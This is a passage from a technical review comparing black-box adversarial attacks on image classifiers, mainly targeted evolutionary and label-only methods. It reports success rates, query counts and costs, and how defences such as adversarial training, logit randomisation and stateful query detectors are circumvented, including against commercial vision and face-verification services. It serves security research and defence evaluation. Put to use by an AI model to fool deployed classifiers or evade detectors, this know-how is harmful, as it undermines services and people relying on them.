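| All-convolutional network | 19.82% | 68.71% | 3.56% | 22.67% | 22.60% |
| Network in Network | 23.15% | 72.85% | 4.93% | 32.00% | 35.20% |
| VGG-16 | 17.09% | 63.53% | 6.00% | 30.33% | 31.40% |

With the same fitness function, the targeted success rate on the standard images was only about a fifth to a third of the rate on the Kaggle images. The standard images had less noise, and while the Kaggle test included images that the network misclassified, Su and colleagues used only correctly classified standard images. They also reduced the search to 300 candidates and 50 generations and altered the networks slightly. A targeted success rate for the one-pixel attack is therefore hard to interpret without these details.

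Random changes to one pixel were enough for many of the untargeted successes on the Kaggle images. They fooled the all-convolutional network on 49.70% of images, Network in Network on 41.72%, and VGG-16 on 15.57%. Random search is therefore a strong baseline for untargeted attacks on some networks, as it was for Qiu and colleagues' attacks with tiled noise.

Changing more pixels helped targeted attacks more than untargeted ones. On the all-convolutional network, raising the limit from one pixel to three increased the targeted success rate from 19.82% to 40.57% and the untargeted rate from 68.71% to 86.53%. This suggests that the L0 limit in a targeted EvoBA could matter as much as the fitness function.

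The classes an attack could reach depended on the image and the network. For one picture of a dog, changing a single pixel was enough to produce any of the nine wrong classes. Most pairs of classes were about equally easy to attack in both directions. One exception was on Network in Network, where it was fairly easy to get ships classified as something else but hard to get other images classified as ships. The other networks didn't share this exception, so an attacker couldn't assume that an easy pair on one network would be easy on another.

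On ImageNet, Su and colleagues ran only untargeted attacks, which succeeded on 16.04% of images. In the successful attacks, the model assigned the wrong class it predicted an average probability of only 22.91%. They attribute this low confidence to a fitness function that rewards only a fall in p_y, the probability of the true class, and expect other functions to give different results. The fitness function can therefore affect both which class the model predicts and how confident the model is in it.

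### Rewarding smaller changes

GenAttack and the one-pixel attack limit the perturbation with a fixed bound. A fitness function can also reward smaller perturbations, but the attacker then has to decide how much progress toward the target class to give up for a smaller one.

*POBA-GA* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2019) makes this trade with a weighted sum. In untargeted attacks, its fitness is the highest probability of any wrong class minus p_y. The fitness ignores perturbation size until the attack first succeeds, so that the search can reach an error quickly. After that, each successful image's fitness is reduced by α times its perturbation size, divided by the largest perturbation size in the population when the attack first succeeded. The paper sets α to 3, so an image keeps the same fitness if its probability difference falls by 0.3 and its perturbation shrinks by a tenth of that largest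 size.

They measure the perturbation with their own formula, based on an S-shaped curve. It gives little weight to tiny changes in a pixel, rises steeply for medium ones and levels off for large ones. They consider this measure closer to human vision than L2. When they used it instead of L2 in the fitness function, the final perturbations were about a quarter smaller, even when measured by L2. The success rate after 5,000 queries was 96% with either measure.

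A weighted sum can also rank a failed image above a successful one. In the untargeted formula, a failed image has no penalty and scores at least −1, while a successful image with the largest perturbation scores at most 1 − 3 = −2. With the formula as printed, the search could therefore discard a successful image. The high reported success rates suggest that the program handles this case differently.

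For targeted attacks, Chen and colleagues use p_t − p_y minus a penalty for size. This doesn't fully represent the goal, because p_t can exceed p_y while a third class has the highest probability. Early in the search, changes in the fitness also come mostly from p_y, which can fall by 0.1 while p_t may rise by only a few thousandths. In the earlier example of four altered cat images with "dog" as the target class, p_t ranks the images B, D, C, A. Without the penalty, p_t − p_y ranks them D, C, A, B, the same order as the untargeted fitness 1 − p_y. The search may therefore begin almost like an untargeted attack and favour the target class only later.

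The targeted version still succeeded on most of the 50 ImageNet images they tried:

| Network | Untargeted success (250 images) | Average queries to first success | Targeted success (50 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 96% | 536 | 82% |
| ResNet-50 | 98% | 492 | 84% |
| Inception-v3 | 95% | 471 | 80% |

The success rate fell by 14 or 15 percentage points on each network. With only 50 images, each targeted rate could easily be off by 10 points, but the drop is similar on all three networks. Chen and colleagues don't report how many queries the targeted attacks needed or how they chose the target classes, so it's unclear from their results how much slower those attacks were.

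In *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2023), Williams and Li avoid choosing a weight by comparing images according to a fixed order of priorities. A successful image always ranks above an unsuccessful one. If neither has succeeded, the one with the lower loss ranks higher, and if both have, the one with the smaller L2 perturbation does. The search therefore never replaces a successful image with an unsuccessful one that has a smaller perturbation. After a success, it also no longer favours a higher p_t, so the final image may be only just inside the target class.

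The attack changes at most 24 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image. It adds −1, 0 or 1 to each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a value either stays the same or moves to an extreme. Every non-zero change has the same nominal size, so a perturbation with a smaller L2 norm alters fewer values. Williams and Li use a population of two and create new images by crossover and by swapping some of the altered pixels for others, as Sparse-RS does. Removing crossover did not change the results, so the attack works much like a simple evolution strategy.

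They attacked 1,000 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 1,000 queries for each attack, and tried five target classes per image. These are the success rates on an ordinary, undefended network:

| Attack | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and Li | 91.5% | 86.5% |
| The same attack with a conventional comparison rule | 87.3% | 9.0% |
| Sparse-RS, adapted to use Williams and Li's rule | 90.1% | 84.4% |

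Under the conventional rule, one image ranks above another only if it is at least as good in both loss and size and better in one of them. An image with a small perturbation can therefore survive without making any progress toward t. The rule hardly affected the untargeted attacks, probably because many of them succeed before the search has made much progress, but it reduced the success rate of the targeted attacks by more than 77 percentage points. Both versions used the same loss and the same measure of size, so how a search combines the two can matter much more for targeted attacks than for untargeted ones.

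Williams and Li also used a different loss for each goal: the margin between y and another class for untargeted attacks, and the cross-entropy for t for targeted ones. After trying 25 combinations of settings for each goal, they let mutations swap up to 40% of the altered pixels in untargeted attacks but only 20% in targeted ones. Croce and colleagues had also swapped a smaller share of pixels in their targeted attacks. The smaller shares in both studies fit Meunier and colleagues' view that targeted attacks need more precision.

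The final images had about 19 altered pixels in both targeted and untargeted attacks, but the targeted ones had a 39% higher L2 figure. The result is encouraging for a targeted EvoBA because Williams and Li's attack, like EvoBA, recolours a few pixels and doesn't learn directions. But their attack can restore pixels that it has altered, which EvoBA can't, and reaching a chosen class is much easier when there are nine wrong classes than when there are 999. Williams and Li ran only untargeted attacks on ImageNet.

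### One search with two fitness functions

Chitic, Leprévost and Bernard, of the University of Luxembourg, changed the goal of an evolutionary attack in a different way. In *Evolutionary algorithms deceive humans and machines at image classification*, they ran the same algorithm with a "target" fitness function, which rewards p_t, and a "flat" one, which rewards equal probabilities for all classes. They state that the two versions differ only in their fitness functions, though each also has its own stopping rule.

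The algorithm begins with 160 copies of the original image. In each generation, the ten best images survive unchanged, and mutated copies of better images replace the worse half of the population. Most mutations raise or lower a few randomly chosen pixel values by 1 on the scale from 0 to 255. Others change the brightness inside a random circle. The algorithm then swaps rectangular areas between images other than the ten best.

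Chitic and colleagues tested the target function on VGG-16 with one CIFAR-10 image from each class, targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn. All 90 attacks reached a p_t of 0.95, in 5 to 124 generations. The version that used L2 averaged about 42 generations, or 6,700 image evaluations. Continuing to 0.95 took somewhat longer than stopping when the prediction changed. In one attack from dog to horse, p_t passed 0.5 after 26 generations and 0.95 after 34.

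The probabilities of dog and horse added up to almost 1 throughout this attack, so any increase in the horse's probability lowered the dog's by about the same amount. In a case like this, a separate reward for lowering the other classes is redundant, which fits the analysis of GenAttack's log-odds.

Chitic and colleagues report that attacks within the animal classes or within the object classes took fewer generations than attacks between the two groups, but their averages only partly support this. With L2, attacks from one animal to another took the fewest generations, 36.4 on average. But when they measured similarity with SSIM, which compares local patterns instead of single pixels, attacks from one object to another took the most, 49.9. The standard deviations are around 20 generations, so most of the differences could be due to chance.

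Like POBA-GA's, the target function combines p_t with the size of the change. It multiplies p_t by one weight, then subtracts a penalty, which is the L2 distance from the original multiplied by a second weight. The second weight appears to be 1 divided by the same distance. If the program calculates it separately for each image, the penalty is always 1 and has no effect. The same would be true of the SSIM version. The search would then rank images by p_t alone, and they would stay close to the original only because most mutations are small and the runs are short. This would also explain why L2 and SSIM gave such similar images and speeds, although the program may calculate the weights differently.

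The flat function is designed to give each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1. For each class, it multiplies the distance from 0.1 by the logarithm of the probability and squares the result, and the search tries to minimize the sum. A class with a probability of one in a million adds about 0.36 to the sum, while one with a probability near 1 adds almost nothing. The search therefore reduces the sum most at first by raising probabilities that are close to zero.

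The flat attacks took between 142 and 552 generations. The dog image needed 238, compared with 34 to be classified as a horse with a p_t of 0.95. Cat overtook dog after about 20 generations, so the flat search had caused an untargeted error long before it reached its goal of equal probabilities. The probability of horse rose later, after about 80 generations.

Equal probabilities don't guarantee an error, however. In the L2 version, the correct class was still narrowly the most probable for two of the ten final images, an automobile (0.111) and a bird (0.104). The model was uncertain about them, but they weren't adversarial examples in the usual sense. Searches that reward uncertainty can also still produce confident mistakes. Those of Nesmachnow and Toutouh produced more than 31,000 images that the classifier labeled as the wrong digit with a probability above 0.9.

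These experiments support the idea that changing the fitness function can be enough to give an attack a new goal, since the same population, mutations and crossover served two very different ones. But they cover only one network and ten small images, and neither fitness function produces the ordinary untargeted attack.

### Larger images and smaller budgets

The Luxembourg attack also works on larger images, but it needs many queries. Chitic's *Evolutionary Algorithm-based Adversarial Attacks Against Image Classification Convolutional Neural Networks* reports 1,000 targeted tests on ImageNet, using 100 images and ten networks. The attack stopped when t became the top class. It succeeded in 96.8% of the tests and took an average of 2,712 generations. If the algorithm still kept ten images unchanged and discarded the worse half, each generation had at least 20 images, so the average attack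 evaluated at least 54,000 images.

Attackers often can't make that many queries, and recent tests use smaller budgets. In Gupta and colleagues' test of October 2026, the evolutionary attack IMPACT reached a targeted success rate of 38.4% with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. GenAttack reached 100% in 2018, but it needed a median of 11,081 queries, so it had succeeded on no more than about half of its images by 10,000. The two attacks also had different kinds of perturbation bound and were tested on different networks, so these figures can't show which one is better.

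## Attacks that cannot see the target class's score

The targeted fitness functions described so far all need a score for the target class t, but some services return scores for only a few top classes, and others return only labels. Suppose a service returns the five most likely classes, and "toaster" ranks 700th for a photograph of a cat. If toaster is missing from the lists for all 15 children in a generation, they all have the same fitness, and EvoBA keeps recolouring pixels with nothing to guide it towards toaster.

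The lists show that p_t is at most the fifth class's probability, but the same limit applies to all 995 unlisted classes, so it can't guide the search toward toaster. Lowering p_y instead would bring toaster onto the list only by chance.

Untargeted attackers who see only the label also get little feedback from small changes, because most of them leave the label at "cat". They can start instead with noise strong enough to change the label, which usually produces some wrong label, and then reduce the change. This doesn't work for targeted attackers, because the noise is unlikely to produce the label they chose.

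In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran RayS, a label-only attack, toward both goals. RayS isn't an evolution strategy. It starts from the original image and looks for a pattern that raises some pixel values and lowers the rest by the same amount, and it tries to make that amount as small as possible. The table gives its success rates within 5,000 queries, with the L-infinity bound in brackets.

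| Images | Wrong classes | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | 54.1% (0.01) | 38.9% (0.03) |
| CIFAR-100 | 99 | 74.3% (0.01) | 3.0% (0.03) |
| ImageNet | 999 | 93.4% (0.03) | 0% (0.2) |

The targeted attacks did worse on all three sets even though their bounds were three to seven times looser. On ImageNet, RayS never reached class t at any distance from the original image, even with 10,000 queries per image. An attack that is very good at causing mistakes can therefore be useless for a chosen class if it starts where the model's output gives no information about t.

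### Starting from an image of the target class

Ilyas and colleagues solved this problem by reversing the search. Their attack begins with a photograph that the model already assigns to t and moves it toward the original image:

1. It takes a photograph of class t and limits each value to within 0.5 of the original image, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. It uses NES to estimate which small change would raise the score of t, and makes that change.
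3. It tightens the limit slightly, which pulls the image closer to the original. If t would drop out of the reported classes, it takes a smaller step or tightens the limit by less.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the limit has reached the perturbation bound and t is the top class.

The target class always stays on the list, so its score is available. The fitness function is still p_t, but the search differs in where it starts and how it moves.

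The change in step 2 must raise the score of t, so if g is the estimated gradient of p_t and η is the step length, the correct update is x + ηg. The paper's pseudocode also defines g as the gradient of the probability, but it prints the update as x − ηg, which would lower p_t. The paper's stated aim is to maximise the probability of t, so the minus sign probably comes from a version in which g is the gradient of a loss. Du, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks*, use the same NES estimate and print the update with a plus sign.

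EvoBA couldn't adopt this starting point without a redesign. Two unrelated photographs differ in nearly all of their 150,528 values, and EvoBA's loop runs only while the image differs from the original in fewer than 1,000, so the attack would stop before its first generation. A version that started from an image of class t would have to restore original values instead of recolouring new ones, and use a different stopping rule. It would share little with EvoBA beyond random changes and selection.

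Du and colleagues avoid a hidden target class in another way, by choosing t from the classes that the model already reports. This makes the attack less targeted, because the attacker can't choose a class outside that list. They start from a plain grey image and don't require the result to resemble anything, so their query counts aren't comparable with those of ordinary attacks. In one test on Inception-v3, they could see the top 20 classes and chose "whistle", which ranked fifth with a probability of 1.21%. Moving it to first place took 10,820 queries. With all probabilities visible, their attack reached any of the 1,000 classes in about 1,700 queries on average.

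### Replacing scores with ranks

With label-only access, even a reported class has no score. If the model returns its top k labels in order, the attacker can still see where t ranks. Ilyas and colleagues turn that rank into a number that rises as t moves up the list:

R(x) = k − rank of t for image x.

This number is too coarse to guide a search, because most small changes leave the rank as it was. They therefore add small random noise to the image many times and average the results:

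S(x) = (1/n) · Σ R(x + μδ_i),

where each δ_i is a random pattern with values between −1 and 1, μ is the strength of the noise, and n is the number of noisy copies. They used 50 copies and a μ of 0.001.

Suppose k is 5 and two candidate images both have t in third place, so R is 2 for each. The attacker makes five noisy copies of each candidate. In the copies of the first, t ranks 3, 3, 4, 3 and 4, so its average rank is 3.4 and S is 1.6. In the copies of the second, t ranks 3, 2, 3, 3 and 2, so its average rank is 2.6 and S is 2.4. The noisy copies show that t is close to falling to fourth place in the first image and close to rising to second place in the other, so the search ranks the other image higher.

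The formula doesn't define the rank when t is missing from the list. This matters most when k is 1, because the attacker then sees only the top class. One natural convention is to count a missing class as rank k + 1. With k = 1, S is then the share of noisy copies that the model labels t, minus one. If the model labels 45 of an image's 50 noisy copies t, the image scores −0.1. If it labels only 30 of them t, the score is −0.4.

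S is informative only near a point where the ranking changes. If t is the top class for all 50 copies of every candidate, the candidates tie, as they do when t is absent from every list. Moving the image steadily toward the original helps here too, because it keeps the search close to the edge of class t, where a little noise can change the label.

### What less access costs

Ilyas and colleagues tested all three kinds of access on Inception-v3, with random target classes and an L-infinity bound of 0.05. In the two restricted settings, the attacker saw only the top class.

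| What the attacker sees | Images | Success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top class and its probability | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top class only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million |

The first row agrees with the strong results of Roith and colleagues, who also used NES with 50 samples per step. Based on this row, GenAttack's median is only 4% lower than this attack's. Alzantot and colleagues reported a 25% difference because they used a higher figure for this attack.

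The second row shows the kind of access EvoBA requires. Hiding the other probabilities raised the median number of queries about fourfold. Much of that increase may come from the slow approach to the original image. In the printed procedure, the limit falls from 0.5 to 0.05 in steps of at most 0.001, which takes at least 450 rounds. At 50 queries per NES estimate, those rounds use 22,500 queries, nearly half of the median.

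Removing the last probability raised the median number of queries by another factor of 54. This is close to the 50 noisy copies used to estimate each score, so estimating the scores accounts for almost all of the extra queries. The success rate fell only slightly, from 93.6% to 90%. The 90% is based on only 100 images and could easily be off by six points, so the difference may be due to chance.

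Ilyas and colleagues mention a commercial service that charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries in 2018. At that price, a median attack would have cost about $28 if the attacker could see all the class probabilities, $119 if only the top one, and $6,500 if none.

### The Google Cloud Vision demonstration

Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, using a single photograph of skiers. The service did not label the original photograph "dog". Starting from a photograph of a dog, the attack produced an image that looked like the skiers but received "dog" as its top label, with 91% confidence. The service also listed snow, ice and winter. The bound was 0.1, twice as large as in the ImageNet tests.

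This demonstration shows that the method can work without a full list of the classes and with scores that aren't probabilities. An attacker who had only swapped in a targeted fitness function would have had no score for "dog" at the start. But one image can't establish a success rate, and Ilyas and colleagues don't report how many queries it took. "Dog" is also a broad label, which may be easier to reach than a single breed. The demonstration dates from 2018, so it doesn't show how the service would respond today.

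### Evolution strategies with labels only

Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, don't estimate scores. Their fitness function rewards closeness to the original image, measured by L2 distance, and rules out any image that doesn't meet the attacker's goal. Switching from an untargeted to a targeted attack changes only which images it rules out. The model must fail to recognise the person in an untargeted (dodging) attack, and must identify them as a particular other person in a targeted (impersonation) attack.

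The starting image also depends on the goal, with dodging attacks starting from random noise and impersonation attacks from a photograph of the person to be impersonated. If the search started from an image that didn't meet the goal, every nearby candidate would probably also fail and have equally bad fitness.

The attack is a (1+1)-ES with some features of CMA-ES. It learns a separate step size for each variable, changes a random twentieth of the variables at a time, and enlarges a pattern of 45 × 45 pixels to the full image. It also adds a pull toward the original image to every mutation, and the one-fifth rule sets the strength of that pull. Without the pull, the search would hardly ever make progress. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random step is almost perpendicular to the line between the current image and the original, so it nearly always increases the distance between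 them. Dong and colleagues prove an upper bound on the chance that a step without the pull is an improvement. For a face image of 112 × 112 pixels, with their usual step size and no learned directions, the bound is about 3 in 100,000, and the true chance is far lower.

The table shows the mean squared change per value, in units of 0.00001, after a fixed number of queries, rather than a success rate. It covers the face-recognition model ArcFace and ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

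| Task | Untargeted, 10,000 queries | Targeted, 10,000 queries | Untargeted, 100,000 queries | Targeted, 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (same person or not) | 5.2 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Identification (500 people) | 5.4 | 8.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 18 | 110 | 0.74 | 2.7 |

In verification, the model gives only two answers, so targeted and untargeted attacks both have to reverse the answer. The targeted attack was no harder and ended with smaller changes, perhaps because another person's face is a better starting point than noise. In identification, the targeted perturbations were about 1.6 times as large as the untargeted ones by this measure. On ImageNet, they were six times as large after 10,000 queries and nearly four times as large after 100,000. The number of classes can't fully explain the gap, because identification has half as many classes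 as ImageNet but a much smaller gap.

On faces, the search used the same settings for both goals. This supports the suggestion that a strategy can be adapted to a new goal with few changes, as long as the starting image also changes. Starting from a different photograph of the same person worked equally well, at least after 100,000 queries.

The learned step sizes contributed little. On ArcFace verification without the smaller pattern, learning them reduced the squared change after 10,000 queries by about 10% for dodging and 4% for impersonation. Searching over the smaller pattern appears to have reduced the squared change at least fourfold for both. Meunier and colleagues thought that learned step sizes matter more for targeted attacks. These figures don't support that, but verification is a poor test of their idea because it has only two possible answers.

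Dong and colleagues also compared their attack with the label-only NES attack, which did worst in all their tests. The NES attack needed more than 1,000 queries per update in their setup, so it could make fewer than ten updates in 10,000 queries. They then tried impersonation on a commercial face-verification service with ten pairs of photographs. Their attack ended with about a sixth as much squared change as two older attacks, but ten pairs are too few to estimate how it would do in general.

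*EvolBA* (Tajima and Ono, 2024) uses diagonal CMA-ES to minimise a fitness function equal to the L2 distance from the original image, plus a penalty of 1,000 if the label is still y. The paper tests only untargeted attacks, on 50 images and four networks with a budget of 30,000 queries. The table compares its average L2 distance with that of HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA), a widely used label-only attack that estimates the direction of the boundary between classes.

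| Network | EvolBA | HSJA |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 3.09 | 3.28 |
| ResNet-50 | 3.52 | 3.07 |
| Inception-v3 | 1.85 | 31.48 |
| Vision transformer | 3.08 | 3.37 |

EvolBA was about as good as HSJA on three networks and far better on Inception-v3, where HSJA often seems to have got stuck. Making EvolBA targeted would take more than the one-line change of applying the penalty whenever the label isn't t, because the search starts from random noise, which would almost never have that label. EvolBA also has two optional features that work because any wrong label will do. One replaces the fine detail of the original image with that of a fractal pattern until the label changes, which would rarely produce the label t. The other adds fractal detail in the middle of a search to help it escape from a dead end, which in a targeted attack would often change the label from t to another.

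### How far query counts have fallen

The newest targeted label-only results come from Yuan and colleagues in September 2026. Their attack, GuidedRay, also starts from images of class t, but uses them only to choose a direction. It finds whether each pixel value must rise or fall to reach the image of class t, then moves every value of the original up or down accordingly, all by the same amount. One query checks whether the model labels the result t. If it doesn't, the attack rotates, crops or recolours the image of class t, or adds noise to it, and tries again. Once a direction works, RayS shortens the distance.

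In tests on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier, with random target classes and a limit of 5,000 queries, GuidedRay succeeded on 40.2% of 1,000 images when it had one image of class t and on 77.4% when it had 30. HSJA, the best of the older attacks in this test, succeeded on 35.5% with one image. The bound was 0.2, four times that of Ilyas and colleagues, so the query counts of 2.7 million and a few thousand aren't directly comparable. GuidedRay's median of 645 queries also covers only the 40.2% of images on which it succeeded.

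Most of GuidedRay's failures happened before it had found class t. With one image of t, it found a direction that reached t for only 42.0% of the ImageNet images, even with up to 10,000 queries for the search. Its final success rate was barely lower, so at this loose bound nearly every attack that found t succeeded. Additional images of t helped because they gave it more directions to try.

It is less clear how often a single direction works. In one ImageNet test by Yuan and colleagues, directions taken from an image of class t led to t 10.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for directions from other images. In another, 47.2% of directions from class t images passed the one-query check. The check tries one distance and the first test tried 200, so the check should have accepted fewer directions. Yuan and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

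*Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* concentrates on the first few hundred queries. Its attack blends the original image into the image of class t but largely preserves the edges of objects in the class t image, since a classifier relies heavily on them. On 1,000 pairs of ImageNet photographs, it removed 60% of the distance between the images in an average of 251 queries, compared with 845 for the next best attack. The remaining 40% is still a large change. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, an L-infinity bound of 0.05 limits the L2 distance from the original to 19.4. On ResNet-50, the median L2 distance was 41.1 after 1,000 queries and had fallen below 19.4 only by about 5,000. A second attack, which took over after about 600 queries, contributed to this reduction. By 10,000 queries, the early advantage over the next best attack had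 disappeared.

The same tests included a vision transformer, a newer kind of network than those in most studies of evolution strategies. It was about as easy to attack as ResNet-50. After 10,000 queries, the median distance was 9.4 for the transformer and 8.8 for ResNet-50.

Neither of these comparisons includes an evolution strategy, but a rough comparison is possible with the one Dong and colleagues published in 2019. If their ResNet-50 images were also 224 × 224 pixels, their mean squared changes for targeted attacks correspond to L2 distances of about 49 after 1,000 queries, 22 after 5,000 and 13 after 10,000. The medians for the 2025 attack are 41, 18 and 8.8. The two studies used different images, and averaging squared changes exaggerates the gap by giving extra weight to the hardest images. The large fall in query counts therefore seems to have come soon after 2018, when attackers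 stopped estimating scores from labels, and the 2019 evolution strategy had already achieved most of it.

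## Tests against defended models

Most of the targeted success rates so far come from undefended classifiers. A defender can train a model on adversarial examples, alter each image before classification, randomise the scores, or watch for suspicious sequences of queries. Some of these defences leave fewer adversarial examples to find, while others only make the fitness values less informative. Less informative fitness values probably harm a targeted search more than an untargeted one, because a targeted search is less likely to succeed by luck.

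### GenAttack on an adversarially trained network

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to a model's training data. In ensemble adversarial training, these examples come from other networks. Alzantot and colleagues attacked an Inception-v3 network trained this way. They used the same 100 ImageNet images and random target classes as in their attack on the ordinary network. The L-infinity bound was 0.05, and the medians cover only successful attacks.

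| Attack | Ordinary network | Median queries | Defended network | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAttack | 100% | 11,081 | 95% | 21,966 |
| GenAttack without its two additions | 100% | 97,493 | 93% | 163,995 |
| ZOO | 18% | 2,611,456 | 6% | 3,584,623 |

The defence stopped GenAttack on five images and roughly doubled its median number of queries. The design of the search mattered more than the defence, since the median on the defended network was more than seven times as high without the smaller noise pattern and the adaptive mutations. Because the test used only 100 images, the true success rate on that network could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%.

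Ensemble adversarial training had performed well in a 2017 competition against transferred attacks, in which the attacker prepares images on one network and uses them on another. The training had not removed the adversarial examples, because Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack reached the target class on all 100 images. GenAttack queries the defended network itself, so it doesn't depend on errors that two networks share.

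### Altered images

Alzantot and colleagues also tested defences that alter the image before classification. One removes three bits from each colour value, and another applies JPEG compression. Both can defeat gradient-based attacks because rounding has no useful gradient.

With reduced colour depth and the usual bound of 0.05, GenAttack succeeded on 95% of the ImageNet images, with a median of 16,301 queries. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 93%, but its median rose from 804 to 2,796 queries. With JPEG compression, it succeeded on 89% of the ImageNet images and 88% of the CIFAR-10 images, but with a bound of 0.15. This bound is three times the usual one, so these rates can't be compared directly with those for undefended models.

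ZOO succeeded on only 8% of the ImageNet images with reduced colour depth and on none with JPEG compression. It estimates slopes by making small changes to single values, and rounding probably erases most of these changes. GenAttack's mutations are larger, so more of them survive. EvoBA's mutations would survive even more easily, because EvoBA redraws a pixel's colour from the full range.

### When the model's answers are random

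A third defence, total variance minimisation, randomly drops half of the pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. The same image can therefore get a different score, and even a different label, each time the attacker submits it, so a candidate may seem fit only by chance.

For this defence, Alzantot and colleagues replaced the log-odds with the margin and averaged it over repeated queries:

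F(x) = (1/n) · Σ M_i(x),

where M_i(x) is the margin of t in the i-th answer and n is 32. Suppose that two images have true average margins of −2.0 and −1.8, and that single answers vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. If the variation follows a normal distribution, one query per image ranks the worse image higher about 44% of the time. With 32 queries per image, this happens about 21% of the time. Averaging helps, but small improvements remain hard to detect.

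It also multiplies the number of queries by 32, so a generation of six images takes 192 queries instead of six. GenAttack succeeded on 70% of the CIFAR-10 images at a bound of 0.15, with a median of 5,888 fitness evaluations. These took about 188,000 queries, 234 times the median on the undefended network. This exceeds the limit of 100,000 queries that Alzantot and colleagues set for CIFAR-10, so they presumably counted each set of 32 as one query toward the limit.

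Alzantot and colleagues also made the test for success stricter by requiring the model to predict t three times in a row. An image that the model assigns to t 80% of the time passes this test about half the time, and one that it assigns to t 30% of the time passes only 2.7% of the time. However, if an attack repeated the test on an image of the second kind in each of 100 generations, the chance of passing at least once would be about 94%. A tester can avoid this problem by rechecking the final image with new queries after the search stops.

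The defence cut the network's accuracy on unaltered images from 80% to 40%. Few defenders would deploy a classifier that is wrong on 60% of ordinary images, although retraining on transformed images can reduce the loss. An untargeted attack on this network would hardly need a search, because the defence already causes errors on at least half of the images that the network normally gets right. The targeted result is more meaningful because, with nine wrong classes and a random t, the defence alone would produce the target class only about 7% of the time. Luck therefore can't explain most of the 70%.

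### Randomised scores in 2026

Newer defences are designed to mislead the search without harming accuracy. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all the logits by a random positive number, drawn afresh for each query. This changes the gaps between the scores but keeps the classes in the same order, so the predicted label stays the same.

In the earlier example, the toaster logit is 11.5 below the cat logit. If the random factor is 0.5, the attacker sees a gap of 5.75, and if it is 10, a gap of 115. A child that narrows the true gap by 0.1 therefore gains almost nothing in the ranking. In a targeted EvoBA, the child ranked first of the 15 would usually be the one with the smallest factor, so selection would be close to random. The stopping test would still work, because the label is reliable.

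Dashtbani and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images, with an L-infinity bound of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. The table gives success rates, followed by the average number of queries per successful attack.

| Defence | Loss of accuracy (points) | NES | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.3%; 1,406 | 100%; 74 |
| Noise added to the image (stronger setting) | 2.1 | 83.8%; 2,998 | 75.5%; 179 |
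| Noise added to the logits | 2.2 | 78.4%; 2,535 | 87.8%; 217 |
| Noise added inside the network | 0.2 | 79.6%; 2,480 | 77.5%; 509 |
| Logits scaled by 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 57.8%; 2,572 | 59.6%; 188 |
| Logits scaled by 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 56.9%; 2,651 | 48.5%; 14 |

The main results don't specify whether the attacks were targeted, but the query counts suggest they were untargeted. On an undefended ResNet-50 with the same bound, Roith and colleagues needed an average of 1,044 queries for untargeted NES and 5,931 for targeted NES.

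Under the widest scaling, Square Attack's successful attacks took only 14 queries on average, compared with 74 on the undefended network. The defence evidently stopped most of the attacks that needed a longer search and left those that succeeded almost at once, probably with one of the first random patterns. Targeted attacks rarely succeed that quickly, so Square Attack's success rate would probably be much lower than 48.5% if it had to reach a chosen class.

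The size of the gap is another reason to expect the defence to harm targeted attacks more. With factors between 0.5 and 10, the standard deviation of the factor is about 52% of its average. If the attacker averages the margin over 32 queries, the error falls to about 9% of the gap, which is roughly 1 for the toaster's gap of 11.5 and 0.5 for the lynx's gap of 5.5. Reducing the error to 1% of the gap would take about 2,700 queries per candidate. These figures are calculated from the definition of the defence, not measured in an experiment with targeted attacks.

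Dashtbani and colleagues tested averaging with Square Attack on a CIFAR-10 network. With a limit of 1,000 steps, averaging ten queries per candidate raised the success rate from 40.5% to 55.5% against scaling by 0.5 to 10, but the averaged attack could use up to 10,000 queries. In their main test on the same network, with a smaller sample of images, the attack reached 59.9% with 10,000 queries and no averaging. Taking more steps with unreliable scores apparently worked at least as well as taking fewer steps with more reliable ones. Alzantot and colleagues report no run of GenAttack without averaging, so it is unclear whether their 32 repetitions were worth the extra queries.

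A related defence answers each query with either the true scores or scores from a second function, chosen at random. A search that compares two images may then compare values from different functions, so it may accept a change that hurts the attack or reject one that helps it. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proves a lower bound on the probability of such mistakes. The bound depends on the angle between the gradients of the two functions.

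Defences that falsify scores can look stronger than they are when tested only with standard attacks. One such defence, AAA, held Square Attack to a 45.8% success rate on CIFAR-10, but a version that Dashtbani and colleagues adapted to the defence reached 81.4%. Random scaling also gives little protection against label-only attacks, because it leaves the predicted label unchanged.

### Detecting runs of similar queries

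An evolution strategy submits many nearly identical images, and a service can look for this pattern. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes several detectors that store information about past queries. Some compare new images with earlier ones. Another flags accounts that send many images whose two highest class probabilities are almost equal. Comparing images can cause false alarms, for example when a harmless user submits successive frames from a security camera.

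A detector that reliably flags known attacks can still miss a new one. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that, in tests on ImageNet, a detector called Blacklight flagged 95% of the runs of one competing attack and 100% of the runs of the others, but none of the runs of the paper's own label-only attack.

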